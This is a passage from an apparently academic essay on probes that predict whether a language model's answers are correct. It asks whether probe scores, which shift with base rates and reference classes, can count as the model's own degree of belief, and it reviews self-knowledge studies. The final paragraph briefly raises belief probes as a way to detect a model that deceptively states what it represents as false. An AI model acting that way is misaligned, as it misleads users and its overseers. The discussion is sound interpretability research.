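Campos and colleagues measured how much of a probe's AUROC comes from comparing programs written for different problems. When they transferred predictors of program correctness between Python, C++ and Java, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. The predictors mainly recognised problems on which the model tends to fail. Balancing the total numbers of passing and failing programs did not prevent this, because a hard problem can still contribute mostly failures and an easy one mostly passes.

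The comparison also included LAT, which looks for a direction in the differences between the activations for a passing and a failing program for the same problem. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what they share, including much of the information about the problem's difficulty. The table gives the AUROC over all programs.

| Model | Method | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
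| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Balanced probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Balanced probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | LAT | 0.760 | 0.666 |

LAT starts lower and loses less, which would be expected if the ordinary probe uses cues that don't carry over. But LAT ends up ahead for only one of the two models, and by less than 0.01. It also uses a different prompt and fitting method, so the pairing may not be responsible for its stability. Difficulty is also a cue that sometimes carries over. Predictors of program correctness transferred fairly well between two benchmarks, and Campos and colleagues attribute this largely to the recognition of hard problems.

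*LUMOS* uses one correct and one wrong answer to each question, so cues that depend only on the question don't help the probe separate correct answers from wrong ones in training. This suits a probe meant to choose between answers. It would be a poor choice for estimating how likely a model is to be right, because the difficulty of the question is often the best evidence available. A probe applied before the answer would have nothing to learn, since both answers to a question would share the same activation.

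## Whether a score can be read as the model's own degree of belief

The base rate influences a probe's score, which is a reason to doubt that the score measures the model's degree of belief, or credence. A score of 0.9 may therefore not mean that the model is 90% confident in its answer.

### The argument from base rates

The argument has four steps:

1. A model's degree of belief that its answer is right depends only on the state of the model.
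2. Two probes fitted at different base rates can give the same activation different scores.
3. If both scores were the model's degree of belief, one state would contain two different degrees of belief in the same thing.
4. So a score isn't the model's degree of belief merely because it comes from a calibrated correctness probe.

In the running example, the team could fit one probe on the source questions and another on the harder set. Under label shift, an activation that scores 0.9 on the first probe scores 0.72 on the second, although the language model is the same and each probe is calibrated on its own questions. An activation that scores 0.6 on the first probe scores 0.30 on the second, so the two scores can fall on different sides of 0.5.

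Some philosophers would question the first step, because they think what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Their objection doesn't affect the argument here, because fitting a probe on other questions doesn't change the model's surroundings either.

The model may have a degree of belief, and one of the scores may happen to equal it, but calibration gives no reason to pick that score over the other. We could use bets to measure a person's degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.9 should pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is right, and someone with a credence of 0.72 should not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fails for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

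*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines three other ways of measuring a model's confidence: stated confidence, the consistency of repeated answers, and output probabilities. It concludes that even if language models have credences, these techniques may not track them. Output probabilities, for example, apply to tokens, while a credence applies to a proposition.

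### Does the likelihood ratio belong to the model?

One reply is that the likelihood ratio behind a score may come from the model, even though the prior does not. Both probes in the example imply a likelihood ratio of 3.86 for the high score. They differ only in the prior, which comes from the team's choice of questions.

But a likelihood ratio isn't a degree of belief until something supplies a prior. The ratio also depends on the questions, because the two frequencies it compares come from some set of questions. The earlier examples give these values for answers that score 0.9 on the source probe:

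| Questions | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 3.86 | 0.90 |
| Harder set, label shift | 40% | 3.86 | 0.72 |
| Harder set, covariate shift | 40% | 13.5 | 0.90 |
| Common misconceptions | 40% | 1.84 | 0.55 |

The activation behind the score could be identical in all four rows. Under covariate shift, the probability stays the same and the ratio changes, so by the same reasoning we could attribute the probability to the model and the ratio to the questions. Whether the probability or the ratio stays fixed depends on how the sets of questions differ.

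### Every probability needs a reference class

Another reply is that the score is relative to a set of questions, but that this is not unusual. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that we can place a single event in many classes and get a different probability from each, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, the same question can be about chemistry, long, and hard, and the model's accuracy may differ between these classes of question.

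Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that theories defining probability as frequency are not the only ones with a reference class problem. Other theories, including those that define probability as degree of belief, face their own versions if they are substantive enough to guide our reasoning and decisions. If human credences have this problem, it seems unfair to object to a probe for having it.

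Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. The score of 0.9 is then the probability of a right answer given the activation and the source questions, and 0.72 is the probability given the activation and the harder questions, so both can be true. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because probabilities are predictions made by particular methods, which can differ from one method to another.

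These views remove the contradiction between the two scores, but they don't make either score the model's own degree of belief, because the team chose the questions and the method. Hájek's problem is also about which probability should guide us, whereas a person's actual credence is a psychological fact. That credence can have a single value even if the person has a poor reference class in mind.

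Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that shows whether a person believes a claim. Suppose two laboratories scan the same person during a quiz and fit classifiers to her right and wrong answers, one using easy questions and the other hard ones. The classifiers could give the same scan scores of 0.9 and 0.72, but her confidence wouldn't depend on which laboratory analysed it.

We can't avoid choosing a class by making the probe calibrated in all of them, because only a perfect predictor could be. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024), a paper about risk scores for people, explains that the cases a predictor gets wrong also form a class, and the predictor is miscalibrated on that class. In the running example, the 50 wrong source answers that score 0.9 form a class in which the probe's average score is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.

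*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) discusses multicalibration, a more modest aim that makes predictions consistent with the data for many chosen classes. But a probe whose only input is the activation gives the same activation the same score in every set of answers. If answers with that activation are right 90% of the time in one set and 72% in another, the probe cannot be calibrated on both.

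### Does the model represent its own reliability?

The third and more promising reply is that the model may represent how reliable it is on each kind of question. If so, a probe fitted on many domains would read a prior that the model already encodes, which would be a reason to prefer the probe's scores to those of a probe fitted on one domain.

A probe's ability to detect a question's domain doesn't show that its score is the model's own degree of belief, because the probe could have learned the model's accuracy in that domain from the grades.

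Testing the probe on domains left out of the fitting would give better evidence. If the activations contain a general signal of reliability, the scores should match the model's accuracy there too. Xi and colleagues fitted a probe on TriviaQA whose scores matched accuracy on EntityQuestions but were far off on MATH-500. If the signal is general, fitting the probe on a different mix of domains should also barely change the score for a given activation. And if further training makes the model better at tax law, the old probe's scores for tax law should rise without refitting.

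The signal should also carry information specific to this model. If another model's activations predict this model's errors equally well, the prediction is little evidence that this model represents its own chances of being correct. General difficulty could still be part of a degree of belief, since a person can reasonably doubt her answer because a question is hard for everyone.

In an early test of this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, each to predict its own success on TriviaQA. The models had the same architecture but different training text. The researchers then compared the average scores on 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

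| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average score | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's average score | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself. If the scores reflected only general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same set. But the differences were small (0.055 for A and 0.068 for B), even though each model was right on all of one set and wrong on all of the other. Each model had also trained on grades of its own answers, so it could have learned which topics it was good at without using any internal sign of confidence.

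A second experiment addressed this by training each model on both sets of grades. After training, B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, while A predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.846. Both models predicted A's success with an AUROC of 0.863. So only B had an advantage in predicting its own success.

Later work gives similarly mixed results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B trained on the same task. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better at judging whether either model's answers were correct, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

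In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons over all questions can hide self-knowledge. Pairs of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign of success in one model usually predicts success in the other. They fitted probes to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then looked only at questions where the models differed in correctness.

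Ashuach and colleagues found that on factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations beat the best probe on another model's activations in all nine comparisons. Its advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect ranking. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal from the model's attempt to recall a fact. There was no advantage in mathematics. Because the study used balanced class weights and measured ranking, it supports a model-specific likelihood ratio on factual questions but doesn't show that the model has a prior.

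Two other results suggest that much of what probes detect is also available from the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor based on the prompt. One of the prompt-based predictors used the question's category, and the model's accuracy was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% in the three categories. The paper suggests that hidden states add little because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which the model need not represent. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question. Its author warns that this doesn't measure how much of the information in the hidden states is about difficulty.

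Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested more directly whether models can predict which domains they are reliable in, though they studied models that answer questions about images and did not use probes. They asked each model to predict its accuracy on different kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading text. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds in 52% of cases, close to chance. Predictions based on the other models' average accuracy identified it in 94%.

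Kim and Moon then trained models to predict their own accuracy. The models learned their overall accuracy and applied it to kinds of tasks they hadn't trained on, but they didn't learn which of those kinds were harder for them. A model trained on another model's accuracy learned that model's overall accuracy instead of its own. We would expect this if the prior comes from the grades used in training.

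Some information about each model's own weaknesses appeared once it began answering. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that a model gave its own answers on five ungraded questions of each kind. After they removed what other models' accuracy could explain, this average had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's accuracy, compared with 0.12 for its advance predictions. A model could therefore contain some information about its reliability by domain, but a correlation doesn't show that this information is scaled like a probability.

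### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation in a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Base rates matter most for uniformity, which requires the same decoding method in every domain. If a probe needs a new intercept for each domain, its ranking may be uniform but its probabilities aren't. Herrmann and Levinstein mainly discuss whether the direction that represents truth changes between domains, but for degrees of belief, a change in the intercept matters too.

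Base rates also affect accuracy, which for degrees of belief is measured by something like the Brier score. We can't use accuracy to choose between the two probes in the running example, because each does better on its own questions. Herrmann and Levinstein would test only on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. For a correctness probe, the base rate on such questions would be close to 100%, so testing only on them would favour a high prior.

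Degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability to be coherent, and how much this limits a probe's intercept depends on what the probe reads. Suppose a probe for the truth of statements gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1. Lowering the intercept by 1.25 subtracts 1.25 from both log-odds and changes the scores to 0.72 and 0.03, which no longer add up to 1. Coherence can therefore rule out some intercepts. The constraint is weaker for a correctness probe, because the scores of two incompatible answers to a question only have to add up to at most 1.

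The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by moving an activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change as expected. Two probes that differ only in their intercepts have the same direction, so they get the same result. Base-rate dependence therefore does not affect this criterion, and a direction could pass the test even though the probabilities computed from it depend on the training questions.

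### A useful score need not be a belief

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often similar answers are right. A corrected score of 0.72 is useful if about 72% of similar answers are right, whether or not the model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that we can sometimes trust a system without examining its internals, for instance if it comes with reliable estimates of uncertainty.

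A score can usefully predict whether a model's answer is correct without being that model's own degree of belief. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight language models and used it to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept. With the error rate limited to 5%, this let them accept 30% more answers than Llama3-70B's own output probabilities did.

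The user still has to choose a reference class, because 0.72 is right for the harder set as a whole but may be too high for its chemistry questions.

A measurement of belief would be more useful than one of correctness for detecting whether a model is being deceptive, meaning that it states something it represents as false. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it isn't lying when it repeats it, so a good belief probe should give the wrong answer a high score, while a good correctness probe should give it a low one.
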